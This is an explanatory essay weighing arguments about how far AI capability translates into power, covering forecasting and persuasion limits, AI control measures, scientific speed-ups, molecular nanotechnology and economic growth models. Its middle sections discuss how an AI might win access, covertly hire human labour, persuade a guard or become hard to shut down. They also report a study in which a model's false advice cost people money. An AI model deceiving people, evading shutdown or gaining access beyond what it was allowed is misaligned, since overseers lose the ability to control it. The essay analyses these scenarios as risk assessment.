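AI Futures Project agrees that forecasting accuracy has a limit but sees no reason to expect it at the human level. It argues that someone writing in 1980 would have placed the limit at the level of professional pundits, and someone in 2010 at that of individual superforecasters, before teams of superforecasters did better. In a follow-up on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Kapoor and Narayanan answer that they never meant a fixed number, since better polls lower the error and AI can improve human forecasters too. They claim only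 that forecasting takes fairly little computation, so a trained team with simple tools can extract almost all the information in the data.

The clearest evidence on forecasting comes from ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs to compare forecasters. It uses Brier scores, which average the squared difference between each stated probability and what happened (1 or 0). Lower scores are better: perfect foresight scores 0, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25. In October 2025 the institute reported 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best AI model, GPT-4.5. A straight-line projection showed AI matching the superforecasters in late 2026. In the Metaculus forecasting tournament of summer 2025, an AI system from the start-up Mantic came eighth among more than 500 entrants. These results predate the models that now lead the field. They also don't directly test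 Kapoor and Narayanan's prediction, which was that AI would not get far ahead of human forecasters. That prediction would gain support if AI scores levelled off near the superforecasters' while models kept improving at other tasks. Steady improvement well past the superforecasters' level would be strong evidence against it.

Even a real ceiling close to human performance might not limit power very much. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a market treats a long series of unrelated events as even bets, when each in fact has a 55% chance. A forecaster who knows this scores 0.2475 against the market's 0.25, which is a difference of 1% and would barely show on a benchmark. A gambler who stakes a tenth of their money each time would see it grow by a typical factor of

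*e*^(0.55 ln 1.1 + 0.45 ln 0.9) ≈ 1.005

per bet, or about 150-fold after a thousand bets. In practice the bets would soon be large enough to move the prices, and competitors with the same model would find the same errors. Still, markets reward being slightly better than everyone else, however much of the remaining error is irreducible.

A commenter on the newsletter Understanding AI points out that reacting quickly can make up for poor prediction. The hot plasma in an experimental fusion reactor is chaotic and would disperse within milliseconds, but simple control systems contain it by responding very fast.

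The prediction about persuasion is narrower than it sounds, because most experiments ask people to give up very little. Kapoor and Narayanan give the example of *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, in which some participants only said whether they believed a claim and others could donate a £20 bonus to charity, though people often give to charity voluntarily.

Larger studies have since shown that AI can change opinions. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 different models. Extra training for persuasiveness increased the models' effect on opinions by up to 51%, and instructions on how to argue increased it by up to 27%. Tailoring the argument to the individual mattered much less. The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of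 information, and the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate.

Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues came closer to testing self-interest in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025). They paid people for correct quiz answers while a persuader in a chat window pushed them towards a right or wrong answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, succeeded more often than human persuaders who were also paid for success, and its false advice lowered the quiz-takers' earnings. But the human persuaders were ordinary online recruits, not experienced negotiators, and the quiz-takers didn't realise that they were acting against their interests. The experiment shows that a fairly old model could beat untrained people at misleading others about facts, but it is weaker evidence on whether a much better model could talk a guard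 into opening a gate.

Even if Kapoor and Narayanan are right about the best human persuaders, it may not matter much. Fraudsters already talk some people out of their life savings. An AI system only as good as a skilled fraudster could hold a million conversations at once, and only a few would need to work. Newman makes this argument about thinking in general, saying that human-level thought at computer speed and data-centre scale might have an important impact even if the world is too complex for superhuman insight.

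### Turning ability into control

The disagreement about premise 3 is probably more important than the one about ceilings. Kapoor and Narayanan describe a progression from capability to power to loss of control, and think people can stop it at the first step by keeping very capable systems from acquiring much power. They argue that many of the limits on an AI system are outside it, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. Operators can give a system only the permissions its task requires, which security engineers call *least privilege*. They can also add circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a safety limit, make its actions reversible, and use simpler, more reliable systems to monitor it.

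AI Futures Project thinks such controls would work on systems near the human level but not on far more capable ones. It cites a joke by the computer scientist James Mickens, who divides all security threats into Mossad and not-Mossad. A good password is enough against an ordinary criminal, but no standard precaution will stop a determined intelligence agency. Spy agencies therefore don't rely on computer security alone, and also try hard to ensure their staff are loyal. The comparison is partly fair, but Mossad has a budget, laboratories and a state behind it as well as clever people. Premise 3 was meant to answer whether an AI could do the same if it started without a budget, laboratories or a state. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra meets its Critical threshold for cyber capability, which makes the premise easier to believe for access to computers than for access to factories.

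In chess, people have tested how far skill can make up for missing resources. Developers have trained versions of the engine Leela Chess Zero to start the game without a queen, the most powerful piece. These versions beat most amateurs and are dangerous to much stronger players in fast games, though a grandmaster with plenty of time should normally win. Skill can therefore make up for a large loss of material, especially when the opponent is weak or in a hurry. An ordinary engine does worse from the same position because it chooses moves as if the opponent will reply perfectly, and so rates all of them as losing. The specially trained versions choose moves that humans tend to answer badly.

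Both sides can use this example. A chess player can't buy another queen, whereas an AI with a small income might use it to get a larger one. The human player also can't call for help, and a player with an extra queen and a chess engine would beat any opponent. Kapoor and Narayanan expect people to be in roughly that position, but it is a strong one only if the AI systems advising them are trustworthy and not far behind the one they are facing.

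Most of the cost of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, went to producing material rather than designing weapons. The plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford that produced the uranium and plutonium took about 80% of the roughly $2 billion total, while the laboratory at Los Alamos, where the physicists designed the weapons, took about 4%. A machine that designed the bomb instantly and for free would therefore have saved at most about 4% of the cost. Judged by cost alone, the project seems to show that thinking contributes little to a physical result.

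But that figure understates what better thinking could have saved. Nobody knew in 1942 which way of enriching uranium would work, so the project built plants for three methods at Oak Ridge, as well as reactors at Hanford to make plutonium. Gas centrifuges, which engineers perfected later, need only a few percent of the electricity that the main wartime method used. Had the project known how to build them, it would have needed far smaller plants. It would still have needed mines, buildings and machinery, and some of the knowledge could probably have come only from experiments.

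The Manhattan Project suggests that a project can depend on human labour and still be kept secret. More than 100,000 people worked on the bomb at the peak, and most of them learned what they had been making when they heard the news about Hiroshima. They turned dials and poured concrete because a legitimate employer paid them. An AI with enough money could in principle hire people in the same way. It would be much harder for an AI to get a government to grant it first claim on steel, copper and electricity in the middle of a war, as the project's managers did.

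The power of political leaders is also evidence against the idea that an AI needs a body to affect the physical world. A head of government can send an army across a border using only messages, which work because the people who receive them expect everyone else to obey too. In August 1991, plotters cut the telephone lines to the house in Crimea where Mikhail Gorbachev was on holiday. For three days the president of the Soviet Union controlled almost nothing, although he was as intelligent as before. The plotters nominally commanded the army and the security service, but they failed too, largely because officers wouldn't attack the crowds in Moscow. This kind of power requires other people's willingness to obey, which intelligence can help to win but doesn't guarantee.

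An AI system depends on people even more directly, because it stops if they cut the electricity to its data centre. But to shut it down, someone has to notice the danger, know where all the copies are running, have the authority to switch them off, and accept the disruption. Accepting the disruption becomes harder as hospitals, banks and power companies come to rely on the same system. Dependence also doesn't rule out power. Every government in history has depended on farmers who could have starved it, but the farmers seldom managed to agree to do so. The ability to switch an AI off is probably a strong safeguard while it runs in a few known places and nobody needs it urgently. That safeguard weakens as the AI spreads or people come to need it more, even if it is no more capable than before.

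### When people hand over the access

Premise 3 describes an AI that has to win its access, money and influence. AI Futures Project expects people to hand over much of this voluntarily, and thinks the most aggressive adopters will set the pace. It considers the AI companies themselves, the government and the military the most important adopters. It notes that in the summer of 2025 the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies, and 51% of government employees in one survey used AI daily or several times a week.

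Kapoor and Narayanan instead expect most industries to face pressure to keep AI under control, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. They cite self-driving cars, where the cautious company Waymo leads the field, while its more aggressive rival Cruise lost its licence and then went out of business. They concede that letting AI do larger tasks from end to end will be an "ever-present temptation". They also leave military AI out of their analysis because, they say, it involves classified capabilities and needs a study of its own. They are open about this exclusion, but it weakens their case, since the armed forces are among the three adopters that matter most to the other side and are the only one of the three with weapons.

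Least privilege also protects less when the task requires broad permissions. An AI that pays a company's suppliers needs some authority over the company's bank account. Each company might sensibly grant this with a spending limit, but copies of one model could still end up with authority over the accounts of 10,000 companies. Kapoor and Narayanan discuss a similar situation, in which a single AI agent controls almost every consumer device. They regard the concentration of power as the bigger problem in that case and recommend decentralisation.

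Willing access changes how much an estimate of danger depends on capability. Suppose an AI has a 5% chance of breaking into the control system of any given power company. If it has to break in everywhere, doubling its hacking ability to 10% doubles its access. Now suppose that 40% of companies have installed it in their control rooms to balance supply and demand. Its chance of access to any one company is then

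0.4 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 43%,

and doubling its hacking ability raises this only to 46%. Almost everything depends on the 40%, which is a fact about managers and regulators.

Access that people have granted to an AI is slightly less dangerous than access it has stolen, because the company that granted it knows about it, can log what the system does, and can withdraw the access, though at some loss. These safeguards don't help when the person granting access wants the AI to cause harm. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that an attacker can use a technology to hurt people without waiting for organisations to slowly adopt it. An attacker would willingly give an AI money, accounts and equipment, and would have no reason to add a circuit breaker.

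## How far intelligence can speed up science and engineering

An attacker who gives an AI system money, accounts and equipment is still limited to existing technology unless the system can invent more. Many of the most alarming scenarios require new inventions, such as a new pathogen or a factory that needs no workers. The danger in those scenarios depends on how quickly a highly intelligent system can turn ideas into working technology when someone has to test them on cells, metals or patients.

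### Marginal returns to intelligence

Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay of October 2024, borrows a way of asking the question from economics. An air force with more pilots than planes gains little from another pilot. In the same way, the *marginal returns to intelligence* are the extra progress that comes from more or better thinking while everything else stays the same. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, lists five things that limit those returns:

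- *The speed of the outside world.* Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- *Missing data.* Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator measurements to choose between them. Cleverer physicists would probably be stuck too.
- *Intrinsic complexity.* Even a very powerful AI could predict a chaotic system only slightly further ahead than people can.
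- *Constraints from people*, including laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials.
- *Physical laws*, such as the speed of light.

He expects these limits to matter most at first, because AI could later find ways round some of them, such as a quick laboratory test that replaces a slow animal experiment. He forecasts that AI smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields, running as millions of copies, would make 50 to 100 years' worth of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years. He is very sceptical that it could make a century's progress in one year, because too many animal experiments and new instruments would have to work first time.

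The forecast depends on Amodei's claim that biology makes about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or altering living things, and that together these discoveries drive more than half of the field's progress. He thinks talent limits how often they happen. The same few people often make several of them, and many could have come earlier. His example is the gene-editing tool CRISPR, which took 25 years to develop from a bacterial immune system known since the 1980s.

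That example is less clear than it looks, because some of the 25 years was missed insight and some was waiting for data. Biologists noticed the repeating DNA in 1987, but they didn't connect it with immunity until 2005, when they had enough virus genomes to compare it with. Other readers think Amodei is too cautious. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion of the essay doubts that anyone can be confident that most of his bottlenecks can't be sped up or avoided.

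### Why fewer experiments matter more than faster thinking

If researchers spend three years of a ten-year project thinking and seven waiting for experiments, an AI that did all the thinking instantly would finish it in seven years, only 1.4 times as fast. Thinking at ten times human speed would bring it down to 7.3 years, so any further increase in speed could save at most 0.3 years. But if the AI that thought instantly also thought well enough to need only a fifth of the experiments, the project would take 1.4 years, about seven times as fast as the original.

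Two people can therefore agree about the AI and how researchers spend their time, and still give estimates of the result that differ by a factor of five. Most of the dispute is about this second effect.

Skipping experiments saves time only if researchers would have run them one after another. A laboratory that can run a thousand tests at once needs as much time for two hundred as for a thousand. The calendar time depends on how many rounds of experiments are needed, where each round relies on the results of the last, and on how long a round takes. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, studies the length of a round for AI systems that design their successors, and calls it the generation time. He shows that if this time is fixed, progress can't approach infinity at a finite date, however much each round achieves, though it can still be faster than exponential.

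### The case for a technology explosion

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI will probably produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. On assumptions they call conservative, AI research effort would grow fivefold a year for a decade after matching the human total, an increase of about ten-million-fold. Allowing for duplicated work and for ideas getting harder to find, they estimate that a century of progress in a decade needs only a 600-fold increase, and that a ten-million-fold increase would give more than three centuries of progress.

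This calculation counts only thinking. When they add physical inputs, they treat research effort as

*C*^0.7 × *P*^0.3,

where *C* is thinking and *P* is physical labour and equipment. The 0.7 comes from labour's share of research spending. If *P* doesn't grow at all, ten million times as much thinking still gives about 80,000 times as much effective research, because the formula lets thinking replace equipment without limit. Suppose instead that physical work takes 30% of the time and nothing can shorten it. Research could then go at most 3.3 times as fast. The assumption about whether thinking can replace experiments matters far more here than the amount of thinking.

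MacAskill and Moorhouse partly concede this in a footnote. If the extra researchers quickly finish the work they can do in parallel and then mostly wait for experiments, a ten-million-fold increase in effort speeds up progress only about thirteenfold. They say the case for a century of progress in a decade is no longer clear once they also allow for ideas getting harder to find.

They have several replies to the objection that experiments are slow. One is that overall progress is an average across fields, so it could be explosive even if medicine and particle physics did not advance. That may be right, but it is less useful for estimating danger, which depends on progress in the particular field that a harm requires. For example, a century's worth of advances in mathematics would not give anyone a new weapon until someone used them to build one.

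MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that AI could reduce the number of experiments needed. Researchers with almost unlimited thinking available could spend the equivalent of millions of years designing the most informative experiments and analysing the results, reuse old data, and replace some experiments with simulations. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, has produced more than 200 million predictions, and MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that laboratories would have needed 80 years to match one year of its output. But its developers trained it on more than 100,000 structures that laboratories had worked out over several decades. AlphaFold is therefore strong evidence that AI can replace experiments in a field with a large stock of good measurements, and weaker evidence for fields without one.

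### The case that experiments limit even a superintelligence

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, makes the opposing argument with a simulation. Luuk works in research at the drug company Pfizer. In the simulation, an agent faces a pool of hypotheses, most of them useless, and tests them one at a time. It can test some of them only after confirming others. Its intelligence is a number β, the chance that it picks the best hypothesis available instead of one at random. If a share *r* of the pool is useful, each pick is useful with probability

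β + (1 − β)*r*.

When *r* is 5%, an ordinary agent (β = 0.1) makes a useful choice 14.5% of the time and a superintelligent one (β = 0.9) does so 90.5% of the time, about six times as often. As *r* shrinks towards zero, the ratio rises towards its limit of 0.9/0.1, or nine.

In the scenario meant to represent physical science, the superintelligent agent finished 8.9 times as fast as the ordinary one. But even an agent that always chose perfectly needed 902 units of time, compared with 9.4 in a digital scenario where each test was a hundred times faster. Luuk concludes that a superintelligence could not make rapid physical breakthroughs, because it would have to wait for a minimum number of tests to finish.

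The same figures also imply a very large speed-up. If each physical test took a month, the superintelligent agent would finish in about ten months and the ordinary one in more than seven years. This ninefold speed-up is close to Amodei's tenfold, although Luuk and Amodei draw different lessons from it. The ninefold ceiling also depends on the chosen values of β. When Luuk compared the superintelligent agent with a much weaker one (β = 0.009), the speed-up was 55-fold. The simulation therefore can't show how much better than people an AI would be at choosing experiments, but it does show why there is a minimum time, equal to the number of tests that nobody can skip multiplied by the time each one takes.

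Luuk holds the time per test fixed and describes this as the model's strongest assumption. A superintelligence might invent a faster test, though someone would first have to check it against the slow one. That check would be needed only once. If it took a year and the new test took a day instead of a month, thirteen tests would save more time than the check took.

Luuk argues that running many experiments at once would produce more results but wouldn't shorten the tests that take years or depend on earlier ones. This argument is sound for long sequential projects, but it leaves open how many projects are like that. Amodei believes many of the great discoveries in biology didn't depend on one another, so laboratories could have pursued them at the same time. Luuk also responds to the suggestion that a superintelligence could work things out by reasoning alone, citing the Higgs boson, which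 physicists predicted in 1964 but didn't detect until 2012.

### Results from automated laboratories

A *self-driving laboratory* combines automated equipment with software that uses past results to choose the next experiment. Such laboratories offer the most direct evidence on how far better choices reduce the number of experiments. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 42 studies containing 63 comparisons and found that the median laboratory reached its target with a sixth of the experiments that the comparison method needed. With that reduction and instant thinking, the ten-year project would finish 8.6 times as fast.

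But the usual comparison was with experiments chosen at random, which isn't how chemists work. If an experienced chemist already needs only a third as many experiments as random choice would, the software just halves the chemist's number, and the project finishes 2.9 times as fast. Most of the comparisons also used old data instead of new experiments. Both weaknesses apply to a more recent paper, *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026), in which an AI agent working through archived chemistry data found the best reaction conditions at about its seventh measurement, compared with an average of 14.5 for a random order.

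In the best-documented large test, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks (*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*). The task was to make a standard protein more cheaply, using the contents of broken-open bacteria instead of living cells. Over six months and six rounds, GPT-5 designed 29,527 mixtures, and the robots made and measured them. The best mixture produced the protein for $422 per gram, 40% less than the previous record of $698.

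GPT-5 didn't achieve this impressive result alone. Between rounds, Ginkgo's staff improved the DNA and the bacterial extract and bought extra ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested. Before the fourth round, they also gave GPT-5 internet access and the paper describing the previous record. The 40% is the difference between two recipes, so it doesn't measure how many experiments a human team would have needed to find the better one.

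The project took six months, but its six rounds of experiments needed only five days of unavoidable chemistry, because each mixture had to incubate for about 20 hours. The rest of the time went on work such as running 480 plates of samples, obtaining ingredients and fixing problems with the liquids. A larger and better organised laboratory could probably have saved much of that time without any improvement in the AI. At least in this project, most of the wait for experiments came from a shortage of capacity, which money can relieve.

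Some evidence also suggests that AI systems have been poor at learning from experiments. Hur and Lee (2026), in *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck*, cite a 2025 test in which researchers gave AI agents shuffled results, which made the feedback meaningless. The agents often chose the same experiments anyway, presumably because they were relying on what they already knew. Those agents are now old, and a superintelligence would be very unlikely to have this fault, but the test is a reason not to credit every good result to clever use of feedback.

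Hur and Lee are building a laboratory for printed metals meant to shorten each round. Its AI will use a quick hardness test to predict a metal's strength, and request the slow strength test only when the prediction is uncertain. They warn that the quick test can't detect hidden pores, which may cause the metal to break. Quick substitutes like this can save a lot of time in familiar conditions, but they are least reliable for new materials, where researchers don't yet know what the substitute misses.

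### Fields with fast and slow feedback

The fields where AI has advanced furthest are those in which a test is quick and its result is clear.

| Work | Usual time for one test | Clarity of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof | Seconds to hours, if a computer checks it | A program accepts or rejects every step |
| Software | Seconds to hours | Tests catch many faults but miss some |
| Protein production at Ginkgo | 20 hours | Repeats of the same mixture typically varied by 17% |
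| A new drug | Years | Often a small benefit among very different patients |
| A treatment that slows ageing | Decades | Many other causes affect the outcome |

In 2026 AI systems solved several famous open problems in mathematics. A wrong proof wastes only computing time, so a system can make an enormous number of attempts and keep the one that passes a check. Automatic checking also helps with training, because AI can generate a large supply of problems and use only the answers that a computer has verified, as Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) notes that people can often judge ideas in mathematics and physics without physical experiments, but progress in biology requires laboratory work. Mistakes in the laboratory also do more damage. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*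 (2026) points out that a wrong command can break equipment or create a safety hazard.

Software doesn't always give quick feedback either, since AI researchers often wait days for a training run. Engineering is also hard to speed up because much of the knowledge is in people's heads. Tom Reed, a former GovAI researcher interviewed by Transformer, suspects that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, AI developers would need months of recordings to begin, and their first attempt to learn from them would fail. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* accepts that data shortages would slow AI's self-improvement, but argues that each step could still be faster than the one before.

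In medicine, designing a drug quickly may achieve little by itself. The company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a biological target for a lung disease and design a drug, rentosertib, in about 18 months. The first trial of the drug's effectiveness, which had 71 patients, was published more than four years after the drug was chosen in early 2021. Researchers would still need much larger trials to establish that it works.

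Amodei thinks better drugs would shorten this stage too, because trials are slow mainly when they have to measure small benefits. This makes statistical sense, since the number of patients needed to detect a benefit is inversely proportional to the square of its size. A drug that works three times as well needs about a ninth as many patients. But a more effective drug doesn't need fewer patients to reveal rare side effects. A trial needs about 3,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case of a side effect that affects one patient in a thousand.

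Some of the waiting is also a choice. Moderna settled the design of its COVID-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome, then waited for enough trial volunteers to catch the disease naturally. Amodei says vaccines of this type took nine months to approve and thinks two months would have been enough. Someone who wanted to cause harm could ignore the rules about trials and safety, but would still have to wait for cells to grow.

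### Molecular nanotechnology

*Molecular nanotechnology* is the proposed use of tiny machines to build objects by placing individual molecules exactly where a design requires. Nobody has built a factory that works this way, and experts have disagreed for decades about whether anyone could. A superintelligence with this technology might make almost anything without ordinary factories or many human workers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in 2014, in a passage Luuk quotes, that the technology would be useful for an extremely wide range of goals. Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested in 2008 that a superintelligence might develop it in weeks or less by designing the first components on a computer and paying ordinary laboratories to make them.

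The engineer Eric Drexler made the technical case for molecular manufacturing in *Nanosystems* (1992), which describes a desktop factory that could produce about a kilogram of goods an hour. Proponents point out that every living cell already contains molecular machines that build other molecules to a plan. Drexler also calculated whether heat would shake the parts out of position. A part held in place with stiffness *s* wobbles by about √(*kT*/*s*), where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature. At room temperature, a part held with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre wobbles by about 0.02 nanometres, much less than the 0.15 nanometres between neighbouring carbon atoms in diamond.

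Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, objected that the "fingers" of Drexler's machines would be too fat to control all the atoms in a reaction and too sticky to release them. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and that enzymes work without them. Smalley answered that enzymes work in water, where many of the materials Drexler wanted can't form. Drexler responded that his machines would press molecules together in a vacuum instead. In 2003, shortly before this exchange ended, physicists in Japan used the tip of a microscope to pull a single silicon atom out of a surface and put one back, by mechanical force alone. Smalley's objection therefore fails as a general proof of impossibility. But a gram of diamond contains about 5 × 10²² atoms, and moving one atom is very weak evidence that a factory could place that many quickly and with few mistakes.

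The physicist Richard Jones raised more practical doubts in *Soft Machines* (2004). Exposed atoms on a small part tend to rearrange themselves, surfaces stick together, and stray molecules contaminate them. Cells cope because their machines are soft and make use of the constant jostling of molecules, whereas Drexler's designs are rigid and meant to suppress it. Proponents answer that a good vacuum and carefully chosen surfaces would avoid most of these problems. A committee of the US National Research Council reviewed the arguments in 2006, concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the speed, error rate or efficiency of such systems, and recommended experiments.

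A superintelligence would certainly help with design. It could examine far more candidate structures than people can, and it might find much better ways to approximate the quantum mechanics of a reaction, which takes a great deal of computation to calculate exactly for large groups of atoms. Progress in protein design gives this view some support, since researchers can now use AI to create proteins that have never existed in nature and that fold as intended. They still make and test many candidates because many don't work. Proteins are also much softer and less durable than the diamond-like machines in Drexler's book.

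Some kind of molecular manufacturing is clearly possible, because cells do it. We don't yet know whether the rigid, general-purpose kind is possible, and a superintelligence might find out sooner than people would. The claim that a superintelligence could develop it within weeks is much harder to defend. Even at one laboratory round every two days, a month allows only fifteen rounds. In those rounds, the AI would have to get from a first component to a working factory, through a series of tools that nobody has made or measured.

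## How much economic output would change if AI could do most work

AI could transform the economy without inventing anything, because most jobs use knowledge that people already have. Systems that could do those jobs cheaply might greatly increase output, or put many people out of work. Forecasts of AI's effect on growth range from under 0.1 percentage points a year to 30% or more. They don't all assume equally capable AI, but different assumptions about the economy can produce much of that range on their own.

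Nearly all the models divide the economy into tasks. Their estimates depend on which tasks machines can do, what share of total cost those tasks account for, and whether more output from those tasks can make up for too little output from the rest.

### Adding up savings task by task

*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) reaches the low estimate of 0.07 percentage points a year by multiplying the share of tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on each. The 2024 draft gave a result of about 0.7% over ten years. *AI and Growth* (Aghion and Bunel, 2024) uses the same formula with different inputs.

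| Input | Acemoglu (2024 draft) | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP from tasks exposed to AI | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Share of those tasks where using AI is profitable | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| Labour cost saved in each | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| Labour's share of costs in exposed tasks | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.7% | 6.8% |

No input differs by more than a factor of three, but the results differ by a factor of ten. Acemoglu's 0.23 comes from a study of computer vision at the prices of the time. Aghion and Bunel raised it to 0.50 because computing costs had been falling by 22% a year. AI prices have since fallen much faster. Mert Demirer and colleagues found that the price of a given level of AI ability had dropped roughly a thousandfold (summarised in Taylor 2026, *Summer 2026 Journal of Economic Perspectives freely available online*). Acemoglu's estimate is therefore best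 read as a forecast for the chatbots of 2023, and it looks low even for those.

Haskel and Corrado report that most studies of the next decade use this kind of accounting, and that their estimates of AI's contribution to labour productivity growth range from 0.12 to 3.5 percentage points a year. We can learn little from these studies about AI that does most work, because the formula is an approximation for small changes. Even if AI could do every task profitably and at no cost, so that the first three inputs were all 1, the formula would give a gain of only 57%.

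### How well machine work can replace human work

For large changes, economists need a formula that allows for tasks depending on each other. The usual one is

Y = [aM^r + (1 − a)H^r]^(1/r),

where *Y* is output, *M* is the work that machines do, *H* is the work that only humans can do, and *a* is the weight on machine work. The *elasticity of substitution*, equal to 1/(1 − *r*), is a number saying how easily one input can replace the other. Below 1, the scarce input limits output.

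Suppose that *a* is 0.5 and that *M* and *H* both start at 1, so output is also 1. Human work stays at 1 while AI increases machine work to 100. If the elasticity is 0.5, then *r* is −1 and output rises to

1/(0.5/100 + 0.5) = 1.98.

More machine work makes the first term smaller, but the second term never changes, so output can never pass 2. A hospital with a hundred times as many diagnoses and no extra nurses would be in roughly this position. If the elasticity is 2, then *r* is 0.5 and output rises to

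(0.5 × √100 + 0.5)² = 30.25.

| Machine work (M) | Output, elasticity 0.3 | Output, elasticity 0.5 | Output, elasticity 1 | Output, elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 1.34 | 1.82 | 3.16 | 4.33 |
| 100 | 1.35 | 1.98 | 10 | 30.25 |
| No limit | 1.35 | 2 | No limit | No limit |

Two economists could agree completely about what AI can do and still make estimates at opposite ends of the bottom rows. Early data are unlikely to settle the disagreement, because when machine work has only doubled (*M* = 2), the values in the four columns are close together, and nobody can measure the effect of AI on GDP precisely enough to tell them apart.

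Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, is the leading advocate of a low elasticity. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use a value of 0.3 and describe the tasks that machines can't do as "weak links". They ask what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share *s* of GDP today, while nothing else changed. Output would be multiplied by

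(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)),

where σ is the elasticity. With *s* and σ both at 0.5, this gives the limit of 2 in the example above. Software is about 2% of American GDP, so infinite free software would raise output by about 2% at an elasticity of 0.5, and by less at 0.3. Jones and Tonetti put all cognitive work, meaning anything that someone could do remotely with a computer, at about a third of GDP. Infinite amounts of it would raise output by about 19% at an elasticity of 0.3. At 0.75, output would more than triple.

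The main evidence for a low elasticity is historical. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Jones's observation that an ordinary desktop has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times as productive. American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, a period that included electrification, antibiotics and the internet. Jones and Tonetti also cite a 2025 estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for the elasticity between capital and labour.

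This evidence is good for technologies that leave people with plenty to do, but the 19% depends heavily on the assumption that nothing else changed. If every displaced office worker moved into physical work and doubled the amount of it, the same kind of calculation would give a gain of about 48%. Firms could also hand over more tasks as machines improved, and Jones and Tonetti note that the elasticity between capital and labour then no longer equals σ.

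### When machines can do the human tasks too

Output has a ceiling in the example only because *H* is fixed. Suppose instead that the 100 units of machine capacity can do either kind of work as well as a person can. Adding the one unit of human work makes 101 units, and output is highest when half go to each kind of task. Output is then 50.5 whatever the elasticity, whereas it was 1.98 or 30.25, depending on the elasticity, when machines could do only one kind of work.

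Much of the dispute is therefore about the last few percent of tasks. Jones and Tonetti calculate that infinite productivity on 95% of tasks multiplies output by 20^(σ/(1 − σ)), which is about 3.6 at their preferred value of the elasticity σ. After that, growth slows to the rate at which people get better at the other 5%, such as calming a patient with dementia at night, rewiring an old building or running a kindergarten class. If machines can do those tasks too, growth explodes. Survey questions about AI that surpasses people at "most" tasks cover the range where predicted output is most sensitive to which tasks AI still can't do.

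Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out what happens if AI can do all essential work. He divides work into bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, without which growth would stop, and supplementary work, such as live performance, which people value but which can stay the same size while everything else grows. He assumes that AI can do any job given enough computing power, and that computing power grows without limit. Machines then eventually do at least part of every kind of bottleneck work, because an economy that kept some of it for humans would have an ever larger surplus of everything else. Output becomes proportional to computing power, and human work adds only a small amount.

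The argument is convincing if the premises are true, but it describes a limit and gives no dates. It also counts the energy and machinery for physical work as part of "compute", which leaves out one of the largest obstacles. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, includes that obstacle by assuming that physical work takes ten million times as much computation as cognitive work. In this model, with computing power growing by about 22% a year, machines can take over the cognitive work after 11.5 years and the physical work after 92. Between those two points, workers keep half of all income.

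That half follows from Bara's choice of an elasticity of 1, which fixes the shares in advance. With an elasticity below 1, the workers' share would rise. The 92-year estimate is just as uncertain, since the same increase in computing power would take about 27 years if it doubled every year. Bara's more useful point is that there may be a long period when AI does nearly all the cognitive work and people still do much of the physical work.

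### Output that buys more workers

In the examples so far, the amount of work machines do grows for reasons outside the model. *Explosive growth* usually requires a feedback loop, in which output funds more AI workers, which produce more output. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, define explosive growth as world output rising to at least 30% above its previous peak within a year.

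The main argument for faster growth is that a larger economy can also produce more ideas. Doubling the machines and workers in an economy should roughly double its output. Doubling research effort also improves technology, and by one estimate it eventually makes the American economy about 25% more productive, even though ideas get harder to find. Doubling all these inputs would therefore multiply output by about 2.5. An economy that could increase all its inputs through investment would grow faster as it got larger. Today's economy can't, because investment can add machines but can't produce adult workers. AI that could replace workers would remove that limit.

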